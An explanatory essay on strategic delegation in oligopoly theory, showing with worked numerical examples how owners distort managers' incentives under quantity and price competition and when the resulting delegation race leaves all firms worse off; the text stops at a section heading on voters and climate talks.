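# Delegation races: when every principal distorts its agent and all end up worse off

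## Principals, agents and the two-stage game

In most large companies the owners do not run the business, so they have to decide what to pay their managers for. Suppose an owner who cares only about profit pays the manager a percentage of sales revenue. Because the owner bears the production costs, the manager has no reason to consider them and will expand output past the point where another unit adds more to costs than to revenue. It is not obvious why a profit-seeking owner would want such a contract.

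If a firm's rivals go on behaving exactly as before, a manager who aims at profit will, almost by definition, earn at least as much profit as one who aims at anything else. So a contract that gives the manager another aim can raise profit only by changing what the rivals do. They see that they are up against someone who will flood the market, and they cut back. Economists call this strategic delegation. But the rivals' owners can hire the same sort of manager. Once they all do, the cutbacks each owner was counting on may never come, and all of them can end up poorer than if they had run their firms themselves.

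The same structure occurs well outside business, so general terms are useful. The principal is the party whose interests are at stake and who chooses the agent's objective, such as a business owner, a government or a lawyer's client. The agent acts in the principal's place and pursues that objective. Direct play is the benchmark in which principals act for themselves or send agents who share their goals exactly. The distortion is the gap between the agent's objective and the principal's own. A hawkish objective makes the agent do more of what harms the rival than direct play would, and a dovish one makes it do less. A delegation race occurs when every principal distorts its agent's objective. The race is a trap if each principal gains by distorting, given what the others do, but all do worse than under direct play. Much of the theory is about determining which races are traps.

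Strategic delegation shares its vocabulary with the textbook principal-agent problem but is a different problem. In the textbook problem, the agent has goals of their own (an easy life, a bigger office) and knows things the principal can't check. This divergence hurts the principal, who designs the agent's pay to reduce it. In strategic delegation, the principal could have had a perfectly loyal agent but deliberately chooses one who isn't. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* makes the same distinction between the principal-agent literature, which studies problems inside the relationship, and the delegation literature, which studies how the contract affects a third party. The paper also fairly criticizes the lack of research on how the two interact. For example, a seller who hires an intermediary to deal with a buyer needs a single contract that both makes the intermediary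 work hard and gives the seller an advantage over the buyer.

An outsider who sees a manager chasing sales at the expense of profit can't tell from that alone whether the owner has lost control of the manager or has hired the kind of manager they wanted.

### The delegate as a commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), reached the idea through bargaining. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, the seller knows it, and the buyer would like to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves nothing, because the seller knows the buyer would pay more rather than lose the house. But suppose the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months. If the seller knows this, the seller has to choose between $16,000 and no sale, and accepts the offer. The agent gets a better price than an ordinary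 buyer would because the agent has less freedom.

Schelling saw two ways an agent can do this. The agent can have instructions that are hard to change and visible to the other side, as with the board, or it can have different incentives from the principal. A private motorist who threatens to sue over a dented car may well be bluffing, but an insurance company's threat is more credible because the company has a reputation to protect in later accidents. Similarly, extortionists use thugs and sadists to collect money because nobody doubts that such people will do what their employer might shrink from. Schelling concluded that "it may also be rational for a player to select irrational partners or agents."

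He also noticed two ways the trick can fail. First, the other side may commit before you or at the same moment, and if neither side can then move, there is no deal. This danger is the main concern in the study of tough bargaining delegates. Second, a contract with a third party lasts only as long as the third party holds to it. If a buyer has bet someone $5,000 that they won't pay more than $16,000, the seller can offer that person a modest sum to call off the bet.

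Schelling used a small numerical game to show that a principal can gain from delegating even after paying the delegate. The game has two players, Row and Column. Column first picks left or right, then Row sees the choice and picks top or bottom.

If Column goes left, Row's best reply is top, which gives Row 5 and Column 3. If Column goes right, Row's best reply is bottom, which gives Row 1 and Column 5. Column can work this out and goes right, so Row gets only 1.

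Now suppose Row irrevocably hands its move to a third player with different payoffs. If Column has gone left, this delegate gets 2 from top and 1 from bottom. If Column has gone right, the delegate gets 1 from top and 0 from bottom. The delegate therefore plays top whatever Column does. Column would now get only 2 by going right, so it goes left and gets 3, and Row gets 5. Even if Row has to pay the delegate's 2 out of that, it keeps 3 instead of the 1 it would have had without delegating.

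The delegate is a bad player if judged only by Row's interests. If Column went right, the delegate would choose top and leave Row with 0 when Row could have had 1. Row benefits from this flaw because Column knows about it and therefore doesn't go right.

### Solving the game backwards

Row's problem, like every delegation game, has two stages. In the first, the principals choose their agents' objectives. In the second, the agents play, having seen each other's objectives. Predicting what happens in either stage requires a notion of a stable outcome, and the standard one is the Nash equilibrium. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) defines it as a prediction of a strategy for each player in which each strategy maximises that player's own expected payoff, given the strategies predicted for the others. No player who believes the prediction has a reason to depart from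 it, but the outcome need not be good for anyone. One of Myerson's examples has two equilibria. Both players are friendly and get 50 each in one, and both are aggressive and get 20 each in the other, where neither can do better by becoming friendly alone.

Nash equilibrium alone is slightly too permissive for games with stages, because it allows empty threats. *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985), one of the field's founding papers, gives a good example. Firm B is a monopolist, and firm A is considering entering its market. Entry is profitable for A only if B doesn't fight. Once A has entered, B earns more by accommodating than by fighting, but B would earn even more if A had stayed out.

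Suppose B announces that it will fight if A enters, and A believes it and stays out. This is a Nash equilibrium, because A is right to stay out given B's plan, and B loses nothing by planning to fight when it never has to. But the threat is not credible, because B would back down if A entered.

Game theorists rule out such cases by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points that nobody expects to reach. This requirement is called subgame perfection, and in practice it means solving the game from the end. Schelling had already described the procedure, in which one works out the rational last move for every possible history, then the best next-to-last move given those, and so on back to the start. In a delegation game, one first works out how the agents would play under every pair of contracts the principals could have signed. Each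 principal then chooses a contract knowing how it will change the game the agents play and how they will play it.

In Vickers's example, A therefore enters if profit-maximising managers run B. But B's owner can appoint managers who would rather fight than share the market, perhaps because their pay depends on market share. This makes the threat to fight credible, so A stays out and B earns more than it would under profit-maximising managers. Vickers concluded more generally that when firms are interdependent, those that try to maximise profit do not necessarily earn the most.

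The entry case is unusually favorable to the principal because the managers never have to fight. In ordinary competition between two established firms, the distorted manager keeps overproducing or underpricing. Whether the principal gains from this depends on how the rival responds.

### Quantities, prices and the advantage of moving first

Economists have two standard models of competition between a few firms. In Cournot competition, the firms choose quantities and the market sets the price. In Bertrand competition, they choose prices and customers decide how much to buy from each. If the products were identical, Bertrand firms would undercut one another until price fell to cost, so the relevant version here has imperfect substitutes, like two brands of coffee, where the firm with the higher price loses only some of its customers.

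In an example with invented numbers, two firms choose how much to make of the same product. Each unit costs $30 to make, and the price is $150 minus one dollar for every unit the two firms sell in total. A firm's reaction function gives its best action for each action of the rival. Here, a firm's best output is half the difference between 120 and the rival's output. The function slopes down because extra output from the rival lowers the price, so the firm gains less from adding output of its own. This makes the two firms' outputs strategic substitutes. Both firms are giving their best reply only when each makes 40 units. The price is then $70 and each firm earns $1,600.

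The firms could do better than this by colluding. If each held its output to 30, the price would be $90 and each would earn $1,800. The trouble with that plan shows up when each firm can choose between 30 and 40 units (the firm's own profit comes first, then its rival's, in dollars):

| | Rival makes 30 | Rival makes 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm makes 30** | 1,800 / 1,800 | 1,500 / 2,000 |
| **Firm makes 40** | 2,000 / 1,500 | 1,600 / 1,600 |

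A firm earns more by making 40 than by making 30, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore make 40, and both earn less than if they had both made 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice is the same regardless of what the other does, but the result is worse for both than another available outcome. A delegation race that is a trap has a similar structure, except that owners choose contracts and managers choose quantities. The test is also different, because it is whether owners end up with less than the $1,600 they would earn from direct play, which is already less than a cartel would give them.

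A Stackelberg leader commits to its quantity before its rival chooses, and so can move the rival along the rival's reaction function. In this market the leader produces 60 units and the follower's best reply is 30. The price falls to $60, and the leader earns $1,800 while the follower earns $900. The leader's advantage depends entirely on its commitment. Once the follower has settled on 30, the leader would earn more by cutting back to 45, and a follower that expected this would have produced more than 30.

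When two firms choose output at the same moment, neither is the leader. But suppose one firm's manager earns a share of sales and so ignores the $30 cost. If the rival makes 30 units, the manager's best choice is 60, and if the manager makes 60, a profit-seeking rival's best choice is 30. The firms therefore settle at 60 and 30 without either moving first, and the owner who hired the manager collects the leader's $1,800. The match is exact only because of the numbers chosen here; in general, the owner would have to adjust the mix of sales and profit in the contract. This answers the opening question, at least for an owner whose rival hasn't thought of the same thing.

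When firms compete on price, the reactions are reversed. If the rival charges more, some of its customers switch to the firm, which can then profitably raise its own price. The reaction function therefore slopes up, and prices are strategic complements. A manager who prices aggressively provokes the rival into doing the same, which hurts the owner.

### From Baumol to the papers of 1985–1987

The idea that managers chase sales entered economics as a description of how large firms behave, not as a theory of strategy. William Baumol proposed in 1958 that large firms maximise sales revenue as long as profit stays above an acceptable minimum. Chirat (2020), in *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*, traces this formula to letters Baumol exchanged with John Kenneth Galbraith in January 1958. On 6 January Baumol sent Galbraith a draft which said that managers go for sales.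 Galbraith replied that the draft contradicted itself, because in it firms cared about sales when they set prices and about profits when they invested. On 17 January Baumol conceded that sales and profits could not each matter more than the other, and offered the version with a minimum profit as the best approximation he could find.

Baumol thought managers behave this way for two reasons. The first is that falling sales weaken a firm's market power and put off its customers, retailers and lenders. The second is that managers who don't own the company gain more from its size than from its profit, since size directly affects their salaries and the range of activities they control. This second reason is an ordinary agency problem, in which managers put their own interests ahead of the shareholders'.

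Another quarter of a century passed before economists combined Baumol's manager with Schelling's delegate. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd had a working paper on the idea in 1984. Vickers's article, which opens with Schelling's line about thugs and sadists, appeared in 1985. So did Fershtman (1985), *Managerial incentives as a strategic variable in duopolistic environment*, whose title states the new idea that an owner sets the manager's pay with the competitor in mind. Two fuller treatments followed in 1987. Fershtman and Judd (1987), *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, concluded that in general a principal will distort an agent's incentives when the agent competes with the agents of rival principals. Sklivas (1987), *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found that firms with separate owners and managers don't maximise profits in oligopolies.

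The game-theoretic tools share some of these origins. Reinhard Selten, who did much to develop the analysis of multi-stage games, remarked in 1964 that Schelling had raised questions about commitment that the game theory of the day assumed away. Myerson argues that Schelling's book helped push Selten and John Harsanyi towards the methods economists now use. The delegation result has since become routine. Fanti and Scrimitore, in *The endogeneous choice of delegation in a duopoly*, call it standard in the literature that firms choose to hand decisions to managers in this way. Papers citing the handbook chapter *Strategic delegation in oligopoly* include work on carbon markets, environmental treaties and nonprofit managers' pay.

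In the 1987 papers, the direction of the distortion depends on whether firms choose quantities or prices. Fershtman and Judd's owners reward production by more than it adds to profit when firms choose quantities, and by less when firms choose prices. In Sklivas's account of the market as a whole, delegation moves quantity-setting firms away from the Cournot outcome towards perfect competition, and price-setting firms away from the Bertrand outcome towards collusion. Perfect competition is bad for profits and collusion is good for them, so only the quantity-setting firms end up worse off.

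## How mutual distortion lowers profits when firms choose quantities

Fershtman and Judd's 1987 model gives the exact size of the loss. Two firms sell the same product. If they make Q units in total, each unit sells for p = a − bQ, where a is the price at which demand falls to zero and b is how much each extra unit lowers the price. Each unit costs c to make, which is less than a. As before, profit-seeking owners hire managers to choose output, and both managers know both contracts.

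Take a = 100, b = 1 and c = 40, with money in dollars. If the owners run the firms themselves, each firm makes 20 units and the price is $60. Each firm's profit is (a − c)²/9b, which is $400 here.

### What the manager maximises

The owner ties the manager's pay to a mixture of profit and sales revenue, with weight α on profit and 1 − α on sales. Profit is (p − c)q and sales revenue is pq, where q is the firm's own output, so the manager maximises

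α(p − c)q + (1 − α)pq = (p − αc)q.

The right-hand side is the profit of a firm whose units cost αc instead of c. A manager on this contract therefore behaves exactly like a loyal manager who mistakenly believes that a unit costs αc. This is the perceived cost, k. With α = 0.7, the manager produces as if a unit cost $28, while the owner still pays $40. The manager is loyal if the weight α is 1, hawkish if it is below 1, and dovish if it is above 1. A dovish manager produces as if costs were higher than they are.

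Economists usually assume that the manager receives a salary plus a small share of this sum, with the salary adjusted so that the manager costs the owner the same under every contract. Pay then doesn't affect the comparison, so the profits below leave it out.

To solve the game backwards, start with the managers. Manager 1 has perceived cost k₁ and gains a − 2bq₁ − bq₂ − k₁ from a little more output. The manager expands until this reaches zero, which gives the reaction function

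q₁ = (a − k₁ − bq₂)/2b.

A lower perceived cost shifts the whole line outward, so the manager makes more at every output of the rival. It doesn't change the slope. Whatever the contracts, each manager cuts back by half a unit when the other makes one unit more. Solving the two reaction functions together gives

q₁ = (a − 2k₁ + k₂)/3b and p = (a + k₁ + k₂)/3.

In the example, if owner 1 lowers k₁ by $3, manager 1 makes two more units, manager 2 makes one fewer, and the price falls by $1.

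### What the owner chooses

Owner 1 knows all this when setting the contract, and still cares about true profit at true cost, which is (p − c)q₁. Substituting the managers' outputs and price gives

(a + k₁ + k₂ − 3c)(a − 2k₁ + k₂)/9b.

The value of k₁ that maximizes this is (6c − a − k₂)/4. Owner 1's best distortion, c − k₁, is therefore [(a − c) − (c − k₂)]/4, where c − k₂ is the rival's distortion. In the example, a − c is $60, so the owner wants some distortion against any rival who distorts by less than $60. The more the rival distorts, the less the owner wants to, so contracts are strategic substitutes, just as outputs are.

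If the rival's manager is loyal, owner 1's best distortion is $15, which gives manager 1 a perceived cost of $25 and a profit weight of 0.625. Manager 1 then makes 30 units, the rival makes 15, and the price is $55. Owner 1 earns $450 and the rival earns $225, the same profits as a Stackelberg leader and follower in this market.

If both owners choose their contracts this way, each distortion has to be the best reply to the other. That happens when both equal (a − c)/5, which corresponds to a profit weight of

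α = 1 − (a − c)/5c.

In the example, the distortion is $12, the perceived cost is $28 and the profit weight is 0.7. Each manager makes 24 units, the price falls to $52, and each firm earns 12 × 24 = $288. In general, each firm earns 2(a − c)²/25b under mutual distortion and (a − c)²/9b under direct play, so mutual distortion lowers each firm's profit by 28 per cent whatever the values of a, b and c.

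The firm loses about $12 on the last unit it makes. The unit sells for $52, but making it lowers the price of each of the firm's 24 units by a dollar, so it adds only about $28 to revenue, and it costs $40 to make. The manager makes it anyway because the incentives set by the owner reward it.

### The owners' dilemma

Setting out the four cases gives the following table (the firm's own profit comes first, then its rival's, in dollars):

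| | Rival's owner does not distort | Rival's owner distorts |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner does not distort** | 400 / 400 | 225 / 450 |
| **Owner distorts** | 450 / 225 | 288 / 288 |

An owner gains $50 by distorting its manager if the rival's manager is loyal, and $63 if the rival's manager is distorted. So both owners distort, and each earns $112 less than if neither had. Lambertini and Trombetta (1998), in *Delegation and Firms' Ability to Collude*, give the same four payoffs in general form and call the game a prisoner's dilemma.

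In the table, a distorting owner uses a weight of 0.625 against a loyal manager and 0.7 against a distorted one, so the table describes owners who first announce whether they will distort and then settle the details. Under the strict definition, the race is a trap only if an owner would not want to go back to a loyal manager while the rival's contract stays at 0.7. That owner's firm would make 16 units against the rival's 28 and earn $256. This is more than the $225 in the table but less than the $288 it earns when both owners distort, so the race meets the strict definition too.

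### Why both owners cannot lead

The lone distorter earns $450 instead of $400 only because its rival cuts output. If manager 1 went from 20 units to 30 and the rival stayed at 20, the price would fall to $50 and owner 1's profit would drop from $400 to $300. When the rival cuts its output from 20 units to 15, the price rises to $55, which adds $150 to owner 1's profit on 30 units.

Now let the other owner respond. Against a distortion of $15, the best reply is $11.25. Manager 2 goes from 15 units to 22.5, manager 1 drops from 30 to 26.25, and the price falls to $51.25. Owner 2's profit rises from $225 to about $253, while owner 1's falls from $450 to about $295. If the owners kept adjusting in turn, they would close in on $12 each. (In the model they choose at the same moment and simply foresee this.)

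Each owner correctly expects the rival's manager to cut half a unit for every unit their own manager adds. But the rival's manager cuts back from a higher starting point, because the other owner has shifted that manager's reaction function outward. Both managers end up making 24 units, compared with 20 under direct play. If both made the leader's 30 units, the price would be $40 and neither firm would earn a profit. Each owner foresees the other's distortion and chooses a milder one than a lone distorter would, but both firms' profits still fall below those of direct play.

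Competition leads the owners to reward sales, but if they could agree on contracts, they would penalise sales to discourage output. Lambertini and Trombetta show that joint profit is highest when owners do this. In the example, both would set a perceived cost of $55, a profit weight of 1.375. Each manager would then make 15 units and each firm would earn $450.

Lambertini and Trombetta also ask whether owners who compete period after period could keep a less ambitious agreement, simply not to delegate. An owner who breaks it earns $450 instead of $400 once, then $288 in every later period, because the other owner starts delegating too. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if an owner values next period's profit at least 25/81 (about 31 per cent) as much as this period's. The threshold is 9/17 (about 53 per cent) for an ordinary cartel, in which owner-run firms restrict output. It rises to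 25/41 (about 61 per cent) for a cartel in which the owners fix dovish contracts and leave the managers to compete, because cheating on it is so profitable.

The 31 per cent threshold is low, since few owners discount next year's profit by two thirds. Two patient owners who can see at once what each other has done can therefore escape the trap. The one-shot result applies best to owners who meet rarely or would discover the other's distortion too late. But the repeated game has many equilibria, including the one in which both owners distort every year.

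### Paying for output instead of sales

Vickers's 1985 article, *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, used a different contract, under which the manager maximises profit plus a bonus θ for every unit sold, whatever its price. The manager's objective is (p − c)q + θq, or (p − (c − θ))q, so the perceived cost is c − θ. Ritz (2005) points out in *Strategic incentives for market share* that the two contracts are equivalent when θ = (1 − α)c. In the example, a bonus of $12 a unit has the same effect as a profit weight of 0.7, so the owners end up with the same outputs and the same $288 profit.

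An owner could also create the distortion through hiring instead of pay. Ritz notes that a manager who overestimates demand has the same kind of outward-shifted reaction function. A manager paid purely on profit who believes customers will pay $12 more than they really will makes the same choices as one on a $12 bonus.

The equivalence has a limit that matters when reading α off a real contract. The sales contract works by making the manager ignore part of the unit cost. If a unit costs nothing to make, as with a copy of software, sales equal profit and changing α has no effect, while an output bonus still works. If the unit cost in the example were $10, the owners' equilibrium distortion would be $18, more than the entire cost, and α would have to be −0.8. The contract would then penalize the manager for profit, which looks absurd, even though it has the same effect as a normal-looking bonus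 of $18 per unit.

For the same reason, the profit weight α is a poor measure for comparing how hawkish managers are across industries. If a and c both fall by $20 in the example, the distortion is still $12 and outputs and profits don't change, but α falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The distortion c − k is a better measure.

### More than two firms

The result for n firms has a short derivation that also shows why it holds. Assume that all firms have the same cost and that everyone knows it.

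Each manager expands output until p − k = bq, when the perceived margin on one more unit just covers the revenue lost on the others as the price falls. Each therefore produces (p − k)/b and cuts back when the price falls. If one firm adds a unit, its n − 1 rivals cut back until total output is up by only 1/n of a unit. With two firms, this is the half unit from before. With five firms, the rivals' cutbacks offset four fifths of the extra unit.

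An owner who knows this sees the price falling by only b/n for each unit their manager adds. The owner therefore wants output to grow until p − c = bq/n. The manager will stop at p − k = bq. For the manager to stop where the owner wants, the contract has to satisfy

p − k = n(p − c).

The manager must perceive a margin n times the true one. Adding up the outputs of all n firms and putting the total into the demand equation gives

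p − c = (a − c)/(n² + 1) and c − k = (n − 1)(a − c)/(n² + 1).

Without delegation, n firms have a margin of (a − c)/(n + 1). When all n delegate, the margin is (a − c)/(n² + 1), so the price and total output are the same as in a market of n² firms that don't delegate. In the example, the two delegating firms produce the same total output as four owner-run firms, which would make 12 units each and earn $144 each at a price of $52. Each delegating firm earns $288, as much as two of those four.

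Bushnell (2005), in *Oligopoly Equilibria in Electricity Contract Markets*, found the same squaring effect in a model without managers. Extending a model by Allaz and Vila, Bushnell studied power companies that can sell part of their output in advance at a fixed price. A company that has already sold 12 units no longer loses on them when the market price drops, so it produces more, and rivals who can see the advance sale produce less. With constant unit costs, one round of such sales has the same effect on the margin as squaring the number of firms. Two companies with the costs and demand of the running example would each sell 12 of their 24 units in advance, and both would earn lower profits, as they do when both distort their managers. Bushnell also found that the effect is weaker when each further unit costs more to make than the last, as it does in most power systems.

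For the running example, the formulas give these results (money in dollars, rounded):

| Firms | Distortion | Profit weight | Price | Profit per firm, direct play | Profit per firm, all distort | Share of profit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.00 | 0.70 | 52.00 | 400 | 288 | 72% |
| 3 | 12.00 | 0.70 | 46.00 | 225 | 108 | 48% |
| 5 | 9.23 | 0.77 | 42.31 | 100 | 26.6 | 27% |
| 10 | 5.35 | 0.87 | 40.59 | 29.8 | 3.5 | 12% |

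The distortion is the same with two firms as with three, then shrinks towards zero as the number of firms grows. The share of profit that the firms keep continues to fall, however, because the margin shrinks faster than the distortion. The distortion is always n − 1 times the remaining margin, so with five firms, managers ignore $9.23 of cost per unit when each unit earns $2.31. In dollars, the loss per firm is about as large with three firms as with two ($117 against $112), then gets smaller because firms in crowded markets have little profit to lose.

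The table also shows how far delegation moves these firms towards perfect competition, the direction Sklivas found. With two firms, the price falls from $60 to $52, which is 40 per cent of the way to the competitive price of $40, so the outcome is still nearer to Cournot. With three firms the price falls 60 per cent of the way, and with five it falls 77 per cent.

### When only some owners distort

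In a market with several firms, some owners may distort while others don't. Scrimitore (2010), in *Managerial Incentives and Stackelberg Equilibria in Oligopoly*, works through such mixed markets. With three firms and the numbers of the running example, profits are as follows:

| Owners who distort | Profit of each who distorts | Profit of each who does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 225 |
| One | 300 | 100 |
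| Two | 169 | 56 |
| All three | 108 | – |

Each owner who adopts sales bonuses lowers the other owners' profits, and once two have adopted them, even those two earn less than the $225 they started with. The third owner can still gain by adopting them, raising her profit from $56 to $108. A firm with a distorted manager always earns three times as much as a firm with a loyal one in the same market (n times as much with n firms). Anyone comparing firms within this industry would therefore conclude that sales bonuses are good for profit, even though all three owners earn less when they all use them.

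Scrimitore also shows how far the comparison with a Stackelberg leader holds. A single distorting owner reproduces the leader's outcome exactly, however many loyal rivals there are, but the equivalence fails with two or more distorting owners. Firms that commit to quantities simultaneously treat each other's quantities as fixed, so two such leaders with no followers are playing Cournot and would earn $400 each in the two-firm example. Distorting owners earn only $288 each because each is trying to get the rival's manager, who can still react, to produce less. In this sense, delegation is a more aggressive commitment than moving first when more than one firm commits.

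In Scrimitore's model, the products can also differ. The less customers see them as substitutes, the less a rival reacts to extra output and the less an owner gains from provoking a reaction. If the products are unrelated, owners don't distort at all.

### When the firms are unequal

The result that every firm loses depends on the firms being alike. *A note on managerial delegation with asymmetric and convex costs* (2015) drops that assumption and also lets the cost of a unit rise with output. Both owners still choose to distort, but if the gap in costs is wide enough, the more efficient firm earns more when both distort than when neither does. In one of the paper's cases, the gap has to be very wide. When the highest price anyone will pay is 1 and the less efficient firm's unit cost starts at 0.66, the more efficient firm gains only if its own unit cost starts below about 0.10.

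One owner can gain from mutual distortion even when costs are constant, and a smaller gap between the firms is then enough. In the two-firm example, if the rival's unit cost is $55 instead of $40, the efficient firm earns $625 under direct play and the rival earns $100. When both owners distort, the efficient firm's manager makes 36 units and the rival's makes 6, the price is $58, and the profits are $648 and $18. The race lowers the price, which hurts both firms, but the efficient owner still gains $23 because sales also move to the firm that earns more per unit. The weaker owner distorts too, since the firm would earn only $16 with a loyal manager, but the firm is too weak to stop its rival from leading.

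A difference in quality can have the same effect as a difference in cost. *Our product is unique* (Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo, 2021) models owners who hire managers who overestimate how distinctive the firm's product is. Such a manager gives too little weight to the rival's output and so produces more. The firm with the inferior product never gains from the race, but the firm with the better product does when the two are close substitutes and the difference in quality is large enough.

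## Why price competition reverses the direction of the distortion

A quantity-setting firm gains from a hawkish manager only because its rival responds by producing less. When firms compete on price, a rival responds to a price cut by cutting its own price, so an owner does better with a manager who is reluctant to cut prices. If both owners hire such managers, both earn more than if they had set the prices themselves.

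### Substitutes and complements

Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced the terms strategic substitutes and strategic complements in a 1985 article. The working-paper version, *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983), bases the distinction on marginal profitability, which is what a firm would gain from slightly more aggressive play, meaning higher output or a lower price. Actions are substitutes if more aggressive play by one firm lowers the other's marginal profitability, and complements if more aggressive play raises it.

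In symbols, let firm 1's profit π₁ depend on its own action x₁ and the rival's action x₂. The actions are substitutes for firm 1 if ∂²π₁/∂x₁∂x₂ is negative and complements if it is positive. This also determines which way the reaction function slopes. Firm 1's best action is the one at which ∂π₁/∂x₁ is zero. When x₂ changes, x₁ has to change by enough to bring that derivative back to zero, which gives the reaction function a slope of

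r = −(∂²π₁/∂x₁∂x₂) / (∂²π₁/∂x₁²).

The denominator is negative because the firm is at a maximum, so r has the same sign as the cross derivative. In the quantity game with linear demand, the cross derivative is −b and r is −½.

Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole published a related classification in 1984. They sorted a firm's commitments by whether they make the firm tough or soft, and by how its rivals respond. Eric Rasmusen's teaching notes, *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, describe four strategies. A "top dog" commits to being tough so that its rivals will be soft, and a "fat cat" commits to being soft so that its rivals will be soft too. A firm with a "lean and hungry look" avoids a commitment that would soften it, because its rivals would respond by getting tougher. A "puppy dog" avoids a commitment that would toughen it, because its rivals would get tougher too.

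A sales bonus is a "tough" commitment because it makes the manager compete more aggressively. An owner in a quantity-setting market wants that commitment (the "top dog" strategy), while an owner in a price-setting market wants to avoid it (the "puppy dog" strategy). The price-setting owner can also go further and make the manager less aggressive (the "fat cat" strategy), because a pay contract can penalise sales as easily as reward them. Not every commitment can be reversed this way. A firm can decline to build a factory, for example, but its investment can't go below zero.

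### Two brands that compete on price

Fershtman and Judd also solved a price game, with two firms selling brands that customers regard as imperfect substitutes. Suppose firm 1 sells

q₁ = a − p₁ + gp₂

units, where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and g, which lies between 0 and 1, is the number of extra units firm 1 sells when its rival charges a dollar more. Firm 2's demand has the same form. Take a = 80, g = 0.5 and a unit cost c of $40.

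The contract is the same mixture of profit and sales as before, so manager 1 maximises (p₁ − k₁)q₁, where k₁ = αc is the perceived cost. Raising the price by a dollar earns a dollar more on each of the q₁ units but loses one unit, on which the manager sees a margin of p₁ − k₁. The manager therefore stops where q₁ = p₁ − k₁, which gives the reaction function

p₁ = (a + k₁ + gp₂)/2.

The slope of each manager's best-response line is g/2, or a quarter in the example. If both managers are loyal, each charges $80 and sells 40 units, and each owner earns $1,600.

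Solving the two reaction functions together gives

p₁ = [(2 + g)a + 2k₁ + gk₂]/(4 − g²).

In the example, owner 1 wants the rival to raise its price. If owner 1 raises manager 1's perceived cost by $15, firm 1's price rises by $8 and the rival's by $2.

The owner knows that manager 2 will follow any price rise by g/2 of a dollar, and that this will send g × g/2 units back to firm 1. So the owner expects a dollar on the price to lose only 1 − g²/2 units (0.875 here), while the manager, who takes the rival's price as fixed, expects to lose a whole unit. The owner would like the price at which q₁ = (1 − g²/2)(p₁ − c), and the manager stops where q₁ = p₁ − k₁. The contract makes these the same price if

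k₁ − c = (g²/2)(p₁ − c).

The right-hand side is positive as long as the firm sells above cost, so the owner wants a dovish manager whatever contract the rival has signed. In the example, that manager should overestimate the unit cost by an eighth of the firm's true margin.

When both owners do this, the margin p − c is [a − (1 − g)c]/(2 − g − g²/2), compared with [a − (1 − g)c]/(2 − g) under direct play. In the example, the margin rises from $40 to $43.64 and the price from $80 to $83.64. The perceived cost is $45.45, so the profit weight α is about 1.136. Because α exceeds 1, the manager's pay rises with profit but falls with sales. Each firm sells about 38.2 units and earns about $1,666.

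The four cases look like this (the firm's own profit comes first, then its rival's, in dollars):

| | Rival's owner does not distort | Rival's owner distorts |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner does not distort** | 1,600 / 1,600 | 1,658 / 1,607 |
| **Owner distorts** | 1,607 / 1,658 | 1,666 / 1,666 |

This delegation race is not a trap for the firms. Their customers pay for it.

An owner who distorts alone gains only $7, while the rival, who has done nothing, gains $58. The lone distorter's price is higher than the one that would maximize its profit given what the rival charges. The rival faces a less aggressive competitor and can still choose its own most profitable price. This is the reverse of the quantity game, where the lone distorter collected the leader's profit at the rival's expense.

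It also means that each owner has little incentive to distort their own manager's contract. Of the $66 that each owner gains when both distort, about $59 comes from the other owner's contract and $7 from their own. An owner who had to pay a manager $8 extra to accept such a contract wouldn't offer it. In the quantity example, an owner stood to gain $50 on a profit of $400. So even if the theory is right about both kinds of market, owners have a much better reason to reward sales where firms choose quantities than to penalise sales where firms choose prices.

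Sklivas described the price-setting firms as moving towards collusion. In this example, a cartel would charge $100 and each firm would earn $1,800, but delegation closes less than a fifth of the gap between the price without delegation and the cartel price. The effect depends heavily on how closely the brands compete. Mutual delegation raises profits by 0.2 per cent if g is 0.2, 4 per cent if g is 0.5 and 26 per cent if g is 0.8.

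If an owner in this market copies the contract that worked under quantity competition, with a profit weight of 0.7, the manager charges $73.60 and the loyal rival lowers its price to $78.40. The owner then earns $1,532 instead of $1,600. If both owners use this contract, each earns $1,408. The hawkish contract still hurts the rival, but it also hurts the owner who signs it, so neither owner has a reason to adopt it first.

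### The sign rule

Both results follow from one rule, and the proof is short if the distortions are small and the two sides are alike. Let r be the slope of the reaction function at direct play, and assume it lies between −1 and 1, so that the agents' responses to each other die out. Let h be the change in a principal's payoff when the rival raises its output or price by one unit. h is negative when firms choose output, because a rival's extra output lowers the market price, and positive when they choose prices.

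Suppose one principal gives its agent an objective that raises the agent's action by a small amount d (a negative d lowers it). This change barely affects the principal's payoff directly, because the principal was already at its best action and payoffs are nearly flat around a maximum. But the rival changes its own action by r × d in response, which changes the principal's payoff by h × r × d. The principal therefore wants d to have the same sign as h × r, which means shifting its agent in whichever direction makes the rival's response helpful.

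If both principals do this, each agent ends up doing d more than under direct play, and each principal's payoff changes by h × d. Since d has the sign of h × r, the change has the sign of h × h × r, which is the sign of r. Both principals therefore lose if the reaction functions slope down and gain if they slope up.

In the price example, r is ¼ and h is $20, because a $1 increase in the rival's price brings in half a unit of extra sales at a $40 margin. In the quantity example with a unit cost of $40, h is −$20 and r is −½.

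Combining the signs of h and r gives four cases:

| | Strategic substitutes | Strategic complements |
|---|---|---|
| **The action harms the rival** | Agents do more of it and all lose. *Example: output, with straight-line demand* | Agents do less of it and all gain. *Example: output of two equal firms, when buyers barely respond to price* |
| **The action helps the rival** | Agents do less of it and all lose. *Example: cutting greenhouse gas emissions* | Agents do more of it and all gain. *Example: raising prices* |

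The columns matter more than the rows. Describing the firms' action as "output withheld" instead of "output" would move it from the top row to the bottom one without changing the market. Principals choose hawkish agents and lose when actions are strategic substitutes, but they choose dovish agents and gain when actions are strategic complements. Governments that act as principals for exporting firms face the same reversal, so when the exporters compete on price, the best policy in theory is an export tax instead of a subsidy.

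### Voters and climate talks

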